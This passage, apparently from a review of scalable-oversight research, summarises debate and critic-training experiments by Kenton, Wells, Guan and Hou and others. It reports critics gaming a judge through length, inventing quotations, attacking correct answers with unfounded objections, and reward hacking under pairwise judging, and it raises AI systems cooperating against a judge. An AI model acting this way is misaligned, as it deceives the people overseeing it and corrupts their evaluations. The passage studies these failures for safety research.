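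The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which left less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because attacking them brought more reward. When the team weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the author reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

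Two other results count against the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, the critic learned only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack correct answers with harsh, unfounded objections. The judge increasingly rejected correct answers, but the answers themselves still became more accurate.

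Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods without a critic. Reward hacking happened faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, than when it judged one at a time. Asking for solutions in numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a rapid decline.

Guan and Hou tried to train models with the prover–estimator version of debate and failed. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover split claims into parts that had little to do with the original claims. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but the models were also small and the debates short. The experiment did not get far enough to test whether the method prevents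 obfuscated arguments.

None of these optimisation experiments used human judges. They relied on tasks with known answers, where a critic can often point to a definite error. Nobody knows whether the results would hold for policy advice or research plans, where a persuasive objection may be impossible to settle. The judge and the trained model were also fairly close in ability. Critics and authors had opposing rewards, but more capable systems might still find ways to cooperate against the judge.

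A more informative experiment would train a model on ratings from people who have an AI critic, using questions that experts can answer but the raters can't. The researchers would keep training after the raters' approval levelled off and have the experts check whether the answers were still improving.
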